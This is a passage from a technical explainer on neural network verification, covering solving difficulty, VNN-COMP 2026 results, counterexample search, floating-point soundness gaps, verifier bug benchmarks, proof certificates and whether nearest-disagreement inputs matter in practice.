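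### Why size predicts little

Tjeng and colleagues measured what did predict solving time on five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The figures are averages per image.

| Network | Training | ReLU units | Unstable units | Classes ruled out by bounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | Relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Small convolutional | Relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
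| Small convolutional | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| One hidden layer | Relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 |
| Two hidden layers | PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

The slowest network has only 500 units, yet it took seven times as long as the network with 48,064. The two have about the same number of unstable units, but the bounds never ruled out any class for the smaller network, so the solver had to consider all nine wrong answers every time.

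Training also explains why verifying their residual network, which had 107,496 ReLU units, took an average of only 15 seconds per image on eight processor cores. The network was several orders of magnitude larger than any MNIST classifier that a complete verifier had handled before.

For a given network, a larger ε makes the search harder, because each unit's input can vary over a wider range and so more units become unstable. But a network trained for a larger ε can be easier to search, even at that larger ε. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 2/255, 6.6% of the searches timed out. Only 1.3% timed out on a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, even though the search region was four times as wide in every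 pixel. Training for the larger ε probably made the bounds much tighter, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84% to 57%.

The number of inputs matters too. Suppose a layer of 60 ReLU units takes the input directly. With one input, each unit switches at most once as the input increases, so the layer has at most 61 on/off patterns. With two inputs it has at most 1,831, and with 784 inputs all 2⁶⁰ patterns may be possible. A network with few inputs can therefore be very large and still easy to search, especially as the verifier can also cut the input region into small pieces.

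Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit always lies between 2 and 6, so the unit is stable and outputs z. Since

z = 4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z),

someone could replace the unit with two unstable ones without changing any output of the network. The Relusplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP uses changes of this general kind to make old problems harder. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in the set, which includes the originals, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 78%.

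### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged a little over two minutes. Most tools used a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and an undecided problem earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks got 100.

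| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck was a newcomer that its makers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and it solved nearly as many.

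The overall share depends heavily on which problems people submitted, so the individual benchmarks are more informative. These are α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
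| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 (12%) |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 (39%) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |

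"Undecided" covers timeouts, crashes and searches that ended without an answer. The published results don't separate them.

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the size of the network suggests. There were only 18 problems, which allowed anywhere from one pixel to all of them to change. When only a few pixels can change, most units in the network probably stay stable.

The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet results understate what the tools can do. These benchmarks exclude every image that plain CROWN could already verify, so the tools faced only the harder ones. One of the CIFAR-100 networks is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so complete search can handle some networks with practical designs, within small regions.

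The vision transformers have only two or three layers, far smaller than those used in practice, and classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because they multiply computed values together and apply softmax inside the network, whereas the only nonlinearity in a ReLU network is the ReLU. Here, too, the proposers removed the easy images, along with those on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded.

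The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. I wouldn't rely on this result, because the attackable images had been removed, leaving hardly any counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

When Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the aircraft networks in 2017, a single property could take days and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

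The benchmarks include no language models. The one set of text problems uses networks of about 4,000 parameters to sort sentences into two classes. Each network's input is 30 numbers that a separate, much larger language model has computed from the sentence, and a proof covers only the small network.

### Stating a property of two networks

VNN-LIB is the standard format for writing down the property a verifier should check. Its first version could not express a property of several networks, so people who wanted to compare two networks with an ordinary verifier had to merge them into one. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) gave the format a precise syntax and meaning, and checked its consistency with Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs.

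The new version allows several networks in one property. A user can declare f and g, give them the same input, limit that input to within ε of x0, and require their highest-scoring classes to differ. Any solution is then a disagreement within ε of x0, though not necessarily the nearest one.

Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions of the format, and four in the extended track came only in the new one. One of these, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", contains 50 problems on the aircraft networks. The organisers had no description of it when they published the results, but the name suggests that it tests whether pairs of networks behave alike. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other four. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck solved 38 and CORA, a tool based on zonotopes, solved 32. If these are equivalence problems, they are small, with five inputs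 and 300 ReLU units per network.

### Attack first, then bound, then branch

Most leading verifiers use both gradient search and complete search. A typical run starts with a short gradient attack and goes on to bounding and branching only if the attack finds no counterexample. It then keeps looking for counterexamples in the branches.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in VNN-COMP 2026, runs a PGD attack, then computes bounds with CROWN, then with CROWN using optimised slopes. It never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Branching therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for counterexamples. Part of the gap with α,β-CROWN may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics card.

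The attack works better on some problems than on others. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples, and no tool found more. On SoundnessBench, whose proposers hid counterexamples from methods like PGD, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The published results don't show which of those counterexamples came from stronger attacks and which came from branching.

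#### Looking for counterexamples inside the branches

Computing a bound also produces a candidate counterexample with almost no extra computation. In the one-input example with ε = 0.5, CROWN's first bound on the margin was −0.3 + 1.2x, which is lowest at x = −0.5. The bound alone doesn't show whether an error exists, but running the network at x = −0.5 gives a margin of −0.9, which is a real error. Gradient search from x0 moved in the opposite direction and missed it.

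The pipeline in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for adversarial examples both before and during branching. Before branching, it runs 40 steps of PGD. During branching, it runs the network on the inputs where each bound is lowest. It also repeats a separate attack that uses random step sizes and momentum and stops early when success seems unlikely.

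Attacks that use the on/off patterns directly can find closer adversarial examples than gradient attacks. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, search within the network's linear regions instead of following a gradient across them. Their attack found closer examples than the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, turned branch and bound into an attack. An ordinary verifier has to deal with every branch to prove that no adversarial example exists. Their attack keeps only the most promising branches at each level, those with the lowest bounds on the margin, and abandons the rest. It also collects near misses from fast attacks, fixes many units to the states they have in these near misses, and searches over the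 remaining units. The attack found adversarial examples on images where attacks that search over pixels had failed. Because it abandons branches, its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) runs a local search on an exact description of the network. It writes a ReLU unit's input as z = p − q, with p and q both at least zero and p·q = 0, and takes p as the unit's output. If z = −0.1, then p = 0 and q = 0.1. If z = 0.3, then p = 0.3 and q = 0. These conditions allow only values that the real unit can produce, and they require no 0-or-1 variables, so a standard solver for smooth problems can handle them. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but the output it computes for the input it returns is the network's real output.

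E-Globe runs both this local search and β-CROWN in each branch. The local search gives an upper bound on the lowest margin in the region, and β-CROWN gives a lower bound. If the upper bound is negative, the local search has found a counterexample. If the lower bound is positive, the region contains none. E-Globe also uses the local search to choose splits, preferring those that match which units are on at the worst input found so far. Splitting one more unit changes only a few of the conditions, so the next local search can start from the previous solution.

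Li and colleagues report that E-Globe gives much tighter upper bounds than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They describe it as formally incomplete because it may stop once the upper and lower bounds are within a chosen tolerance, and the result is undecided if zero still lies between them. The solver also lets p·q be slightly above zero, so it is safest to check any counterexample by running the network on it.

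### Choosing branches in 2026

The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues tries two splits in a row before choosing one, and these trials can also settle whether an unstable unit is on or off. Suppose the bounds allow a unit's input to be as low as −2, so the unit is unstable. The verifier tries splitting another unit and finds that the first unit's input is at least 0.1 in one half and at least 0.3 in the other. Every network input lies in one of the halves, so the first unit must always be on. The verifier can fix it as on for the rest of the search, even if it never makes the split it tried.

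Davis and colleagues use this deduction in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. CROWN chooses each unit's lower line based on that unit's bounds. Tightening one bound can change which line it chooses and loosen another bound, so the bounds are no longer guaranteed to only improve.

The verifier also has to choose the order in which it visits the branches. A good order can save most of the work when the property is false, because the search can end at the first counterexample. When the property is true, the verifier has to close every branch, and the order doesn't change how many there are. ACT takes parts of its search from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), which deals with this order, and from *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

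The best way to branch also depends on the distance measure. The measures used so far limit how much the pixels change, while *L0* limits only how many change. With ε = 5, an attacker may set any five pixels to any value. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, so a verifier can't check them one by one.

A verifier can cover many small sets of pixels by checking a few larger sets that contain them. Suppose an attacker may change any two of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. There are six possible pairs, and each lies inside {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}. If the verifier can prove for each triple that the model's answer stays the same when all three pixels vary freely, it has covered the six pairs with three proofs.

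*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) builds its search on this idea. Earlier tools required every changed pixel to lie inside the chosen set. A branch in FOCUSBRANCH can also require only some of the changed pixels to lie inside the set and let the others be anywhere. A single proof for such a branch can rule out a very large number of combinations. If the proof fails, the method splits the set into smaller ones or fixes the location of one more changed pixel. When there is nothing left to split, it uses a mixed-integer solver.

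At ε = 5, FOCUSBRANCH verified 87% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 86% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier tool verified 43% and 61%, respectively. The problems came from MNIST, an MNIST-like dataset of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, from which only ten images were used.

### When the search runs out of time

If the search times out on the any-error problem, the user has neither a counterexample nor a proof for that region. A longer time limit may help, but often not by much. In the worst case, each further level of splits doubles the number of subproblems, so a limit ten times as long allows only about three more levels.

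If a check times out during the search for the nearest error, the bounds already found remain valid. Suppose a verifier has proved that there is no error within 0.02 of x0, an attack has found one at 0.04, and the check at 0.03 times out. The user can try again at 0.025, where the region is smaller and fewer units are unstable. A proof there would raise the lower bound to 0.025.

With two models, the user can also fall back on proofs for each model separately. If the proofs show that both models give every point within 0.02 of x0 the same class as x0, their nearest disagreement is more than 0.02 away.

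Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two models is more robust. Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 came in a normal and a wider version:

| | Normal | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Proven robust | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| Correct but broken by a counterexample | 10.9% | 10.8% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the two rows above it from the first. Neither the proofs nor the counterexamples show which network is more robust. The normal network has a clearly larger share of images proved robust, but its true share is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may be less robust, or it may only be harder to verify.

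The images left undecided may be less safe than the rest. A proof needs tighter bounds, and so more splits, when the lowest margin in the region is close to zero. The undecided images therefore probably include many whose nearest error is slightly closer or slightly farther than ε. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss an existing example on such images. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that an undecided image is safe, and the user has no other evidence.

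## Can a solver's answer be trusted for the deployed model?

A solver gives no answer if its search times out, and its answer can be wrong even if the search finishes. A wrong counterexample can be caught by running the deployed model on it once. There is no similarly simple check for a false proof, so trusting a proof means trusting the solver's code, its arithmetic and its description of the network.

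Even the easy check needs care in a search for the nearest error, because the result lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. The deployed model may compute a slightly positive margin there and still return the original class. Requiring the new class's score to exceed the others by a small amount, as in the MIPVerify example, avoids this and moves the result only slightly farther from the original input.

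### Rounding and the order of addition

Most exact solvers treat a network as a function of real numbers. The deployed model uses *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes the margin 1000 + 1 − 1000 − 0.5, whose true value is 0.5.

- From left to right, 1000 + 1 is 1001, which the machine rounds to 1000. Subtracting 1000 leaves 0, and the margin comes out as −0.5.
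- If the machine subtracts 1000 before adding 1, it never has to round, and the margin comes out as 0.5.

The same network with the same input therefore gives two different answers. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images the model processes at once. When many processors share the work, the order can also change from run to run.

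In an ordinary network, rounding barely affects the minimum distortion. In the one-input example, the margin near −0.3 changes by 4.5 per unit of x, so a rounding error of 0.000001 in the margin moves the boundary by about 0.0000002, far less than the binary search's tolerance of 0.001. Rounding matters when the lowest margin in a region is almost zero, because it can then change whether the region contains an error.

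Rounding also matters when two models share a decision boundary. In the pruning example, f and g have equal margins for inputs near 0.8, so in real arithmetic they never disagree there. But if their programs add the terms in different orders, one margin may come out just above zero and the other just below, making the models disagree. This can happen even with one network run on two machines. Kleine Büning and colleagues deal with ties by putting a threshold on f's lead, which also excludes these inputs as long as the threshold is larger than the rounding errors.

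### Errors in regions that a solver had cleared

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for proofs that fail because of rounding. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, both with PGD adversarial training, and used the solver MIPVerify. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no input within ε was misclassified. They used the solver to find the input in that region with the lowest margin, then changed its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time, keeping the changes that lowered the margin. If the network's answer changed while the input was still within ε, the proof was false for the program that ran the network.

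They tried 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 proofs they broke.

| How the program computes the layers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
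| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total, they broke 82 of 320. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate, did worst. In 18 cases, the solver's lowest-margin input fooled the program without further changes.

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary proof fails, because Jia and Rinard adjusted every image until its proof was close to failing. But they also mention that large-scale tests had found occasional wrong results from both Reluplex and MIPVerify without any deliberate attempt to cause them.

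An incomplete verifier has some protection against this. CROWN's bound is usually below the true lowest margin, so it can't verify a region where that margin is almost zero. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false proof, and they found errors with all five programs.

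For someone checking a network they trained themselves, it seems sensible to leave a buffer against rounding errors, for example by proving that there is no error within 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. The largest margin that the random changes overcame in these tests was 0.00032. Jia and Rinard reject buffers because they guarantee nothing, and because whoever builds the network can scale up its scores, which also scales up the rounding errors.

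### Networks built to pass verification

A solver's answer is harder to trust when the network comes from an untrusted source. *No Soundness in the Real World* separates theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program might produce. To show that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity added a hidden mechanism to an MNIST network. A few extra units detect the numerical precision or the order of addition, and in certain environments they make the network misclassify nearly all images.

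They built five such networks, two that react to precision and three that react to order. Accuracy is 98.11% when the mechanism is inactive and 0.11% when it is active. On the same graphics card, one network had 0.11% accuracy when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

A practically sound verifier should not prove that such a network is robust. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, on 100 images. All ten detected the easiest of the three order-based mechanisms, but all ten failed on the hardest one and on a precision-based one. Four detected the middle one, which the paper attributes to luck. The hardest mechanism never became active in any of the eight environments tested, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than a working attack. The other mechanisms became active in ordinary software.

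### Problems with known answers

Verifiers are also large programs that may contain bugs. Most benchmarks can't reveal a false proof, because nobody knows the right answer unless some tool finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. The training makes each network wrong at the chosen inputs but correct and robust on most others, so a gradient attack is unlikely to find an error. The counterexamples have to be hidden because a verifier starts with an attack, which would find an easy counterexample and end the run before the verifier tried to prove anything. The benchmark has 26 networks of several designs, including transformers, with 206 hidden counterexamples.

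VNN-COMP has used its own version since 2025. Every problem that year had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states that any reported proof was probably a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and several tools proved 14 of them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, gave one. At least seven of NeuralSAT's wrong answers were on problems for which α,β-CROWN had an accepted counterexample, so each of these was either a false proof or an invalid counterexample to a property that was false.

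A benchmark can also use properties known to be true, which exposes false alarms and missed proofs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers this way and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug in popular ones.

#### Comparing bounds with actual runs

*Detecting unsoundness in neural network verifiers via concrete-abstract consistency* (Liu and Sui, 2026) describes another test, which compares a verifier's bounds with actual runs of the network and needs no known answers. In the one-input example with ε = 0.5, a correct verifier bounds the hidden unit's input z between −0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a buggy verifier gives an upper bound of 0.3. Running the network at x = −0.45 gives z = 0.35, which proves the bound false.

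This check can catch a bug even when the verifier's final answer is right. But it has to sample an input that breaks a bound, so passing it doesn't prove that the bounds are correct. ACT includes this check, according to Ladner and colleagues, but it still gave wrong answers in VNN-COMP 2026. In three of them, it reported violations of aircraft properties that several other tools had proved, and a check on bounds isn't designed to catch false violations.

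### Rules and wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. Earlier rounds let a counterexample break the property's limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. The one-input example has no error within 0.29995, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = −0.30004, where the margin is negative. Both the proof and the counterexample would then have counted.

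The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network on it with fixed software and check the output:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong.
- If the output breaks the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, they put the counterexample in a separate class. It earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

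Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might fail on another machine. The rule makes the decision repeatable, but the decision may not hold for every deployment.

With a penalty of 150 points, one wrong answer cancels 15 right ones. Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong answers | Problems solved |
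|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These mistakes include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early one-person project, did poorly partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples, according to its developer. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the sentence-classification problems, but it made 86 of its mistakes on that benchmark, and the penalties reduced its score there to zero. α,β-CROWN solved six more problems than Vibecheck on the hidden-counterexample benchmark but lost first place there because of its one mistake.

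A tool that gives few wrong answers isn't necessarily sound. SobolBox samples inputs and uses optimisation to estimate the range of a network's outputs. If the estimated range contains no violation, it reports that the property holds, though its developer says this is not a proof. The organisers accepted 204 of these reports as correct, and SobolBox gave only two wrong answers of any kind.

### Outward rounding

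A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting range is certain to contain the result in real arithmetic. It also contains the deployed result if the deployed program uses the same precision and adds in the same order. PyRAT's makers, for example, claim floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, though it also uses graphics cards for large networks.

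Outward rounding can fail when the deployed program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose the verifier computes 1000 − 1000 + 1 on the three-digit machine. Every step is exact, so its range contains only 1. A deployed program that computes 1000 + 1 − 1000 gets 0, which is outside the range, because 1001 rounds to 1000. To cover every order, the verifier would have to find one whose bounds contain the results of all the others, and *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures that this is NP-hard in general. A practical alternative is to fix the deployed program's order and precision and make the verifier follow them. The user then gives up optimisations such as the Winograd method or lower-precision hardware, unless someone extends the verifier to cover them.

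### Exact arithmetic

A solver could avoid rounding by calculating with fractions. Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow for the amount of computation in a neural network. The bounds l and u for every unit would also have to be exact, or errors would enter before the solver started. Even then, the proof would apply only to a deployed model that calculates exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that does.

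Restricting the network's numbers is more practical. If all activations and weights are multiples of 0.1, every product is a multiple of 0.01, and so is every sum of products. As long as the total rounding error stays below 0.005, rounding the sum to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. The solver and the deployed program then compute the same function. However, the user has to train and deploy a quantised network, and in 2020 Jia and Rinard considered robust training for such networks relatively unexplored.

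Verifiers can also check the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations, instead of a mathematical description of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven software verifiers on 912 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. About 12% of the results were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the 213 wrong answers, 203 were false alarms and ten were false proofs, all from one tool.

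### Proof certificates

A solver can also write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Take the claim that the one-input network has no error within 0.25. The certificate splits the hidden unit into its two states and gives a contradiction for each:

- **Off.** An error needs 0.8 − x ≤ 0, and the region requires x ≤ 0.25. Adding the two gives 0.8 ≤ 0.25, which is false.
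- **On.** An error needs 1.35 + 4.5x ≤ 0, and the region requires −x ≤ 0.25. Multiplying the second condition by 4.5 and adding it to the first gives 1.35 ≤ 1.125, which is also false.

Once the solver has found the split and the multipliers, the checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and that the sums are right, which it can do with exact fractions. If a bug or rounding error in the solver produces an invalid certificate, a correct checker will reject it.

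The main drawback of a certificate is its size, because it must include a contradiction for every case that the search closes. Even on small networks, the searches described earlier went through tens or hundreds of thousands of subproblems. A solver that works with rounded numbers may also find multipliers that don't quite give a contradiction in exact arithmetic, and it then has to repair them or search further.

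This kind of certificate applies to the network in real arithmetic, so the user still needs a separate bound on the deployed program's rounding errors. Researchers have also tried proving that the verifier's own code is correct, but this approach has the same limitation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one such formally verified certifier. VNN-COMP doesn't yet ask for certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

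## Does a nearest disagreement matter for the inputs a model will meet?

If the solver is right and the deployed models behave exactly as its description of them implies, the nearest disagreement is an input on which the two models give different answers. But that input might never be sent to either model, so how much it matters depends largely on who or what chooses the inputs.

A nearest disagreement matters when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a company replaces its spam filter with a pruned copy, and the two disagree on one message in a billion. Such a message would hardly ever appear in ordinary mail, but a spammer only has to find one that the old filter would have blocked and the new one lets through. The distance from the spammer's original message to the nearest such message gives some idea of how little the spammer has to change.

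Rare failures also matter when each one does serious harm. A collision-avoidance network that gives advice once a second makes a million decisions in under twelve days, so a fault that affects one decision in a million would soon turn up somewhere in a fleet. Testing on more data of the same kind may never expose the fault. In the one-input example, f and its pruned copy g give identical outputs on all the data, so more of it would not reveal that they disagree below −0.3.

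One argument against worst-case search is that it finds disagreements too easily. Pruning and retraining almost always shift a network's decision boundary a little, and the two networks disagree on the inputs between the old boundary and the new one. Kleine Büning and colleagues found that a solver allowed to use any valid image can return a meaningless pattern. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that such a check is too strict and tells the user too little. If one compressed network deviates too far from the original on 0.5% of inputs and another does so on 10%, both fail, although most people would much prefer the first.

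### Small balls contain few new images

The usual way to avoid meaningless inputs is to stay close to real data points. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that the resulting regions are too small to be of much use. They measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. In every class, even the two closest images were well over 0.05 apart under L∞, and 0.05 was the largest budget in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP. Moving a stroke one pixel to the right is enough to turn some pixels from black to white, which makes the L∞ distance close to 1.

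A verifier could therefore prove that two models agree within 0.05 of every training image without covering a single test image. A larger radius doesn't solve the problem, because the region around a training image starts to include errors before it reaches the new images. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, the training image closest to a new handwritten 1 has an adversarial example at distance 0.2, which the network classifies as an 8, and the new 1 is much farther away.

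They propose describing the region by the states of the network's hidden units. For each class, they record which units are on for nearly all the training images and which are off for nearly all of them. In their smallest example, a network has six hidden units and one class has ten training points. Eight points give the states on, off, off, on, off, on, and the other two differ only in the second unit. The *activation pattern* for this class fixes five units and leaves the second free. The region is every input that produces these five states, however far it is from any data point.

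For the digit 1, they fixed every unit that was in the same state for at least 99% of the training images. The verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. Fixing only the units that never varied gave a pattern that covered 1,124 of those images, but it also covered eight images of other digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), a follow-up, describes small balls around data points as "simple but extremely overfitted" and looks for patterns that fix as few units as possible while still allowing a proof, which makes the region of inputs they cover as large as possible.

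Activation patterns can also exclude the very inputs that a search is meant to find. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples from the competition. Once they required the inputs to follow the pattern as well, they could prove six of the seven robust at ε = 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist, but they lie outside the pattern, and an attacker has no reason to stay inside it. (A deployed system could check the pattern and refuse other inputs. For the digit 1, it would refuse 16% of genuine ones.)

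The same thing happens with two models. In the one-input example, the hidden unit of f is off at every data point, so the pattern is "off" and the region is everything from −0.1 upwards. The models agree throughout this region, which is easy to prove. The region is far larger than a ball around a data point, but it leaves out the disagreements below −0.3.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

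Distance is also a poor guide to what an image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small changes to an image that change the digit a person sees but not the model's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but the models it describes still classify the image as a 3. An ordinary search for adversarial examples can't find such errors, because it looks for inputs where the model's answer changes.

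To make these images automatically, the researchers took a test image and looked for the closest training image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then moved the test image towards it as far as the limit on changes allowed. One of them also edited images by hand. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with unaltered digits. The table shows how often at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

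| Budget (L∞) | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These figures roughly show how far from x0 its label can be trusted. On MNIST, the label is already unreliable for a fair number of images at 0.3, and at 0.4 a person who tries can nearly always change the digit. Carlini and colleagues found the nearest errors on their ordinary network at about 0.04, far below both distances. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the common budget of 8/255, reliably fooled human labellers.

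The most awkward result concerns a model that an earlier team had proved would keep the correct label on 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, about what the proof would suggest. But it matched the human labels on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the 50 images made by hand. The proof is correct, but it requires the model to keep the original label even when the change makes people see a different digit, such as a 5 instead of a 3.

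Training for a larger ε made this problem worse. On images whose human label had changed after alteration at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD for ε = 0.3 never did. The test set doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an unlimited supply of such digits might not include their altered images, so these too may be inputs that a digit classifier rarely receives.

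A better distance would put every image of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify images perfectly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and picking the closest.

Comparing two models avoids part of this difficulty, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, whatever the correct label is. But if both still output 3 when the image has become a 5, they satisfy Top-1 equivalence on that image even though both are wrong. If g correctly switches to 5 while f doesn't, the search reports this improvement as a disagreement.

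### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

The simplest restriction is a range for each input. Pixels must lie between 0 and 1, and an aircraft's speed must be one it can fly at. But ranges apply to each input separately, so they still allow impossible combinations. For example, a solver might report that two models for assessing loan applications disagree about a 20-year-old who has worked for 25 years, since each number is plausible by itself.

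A constraint between the features, such as "years worked is at most age minus 15", rules this applicant out. It is linear, so it can go directly into a mixed-integer program. Other constraints require whole numbers, or exactly one choice from a list. Adding constraints can only leave the nearest disagreement where it is, move it farther away or remove it. In the forest example, allowing only whole numbers moved it from just over 2 to exactly 3.

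This assumes that the constraints hold for the inputs the models receive. A typing error can put an age of 20 and 25 years of work on a real application, and the two models will then give different answers. Enforcing the constraint in the deployed system as well is safer, because the system then rejects the form before it reaches either model.

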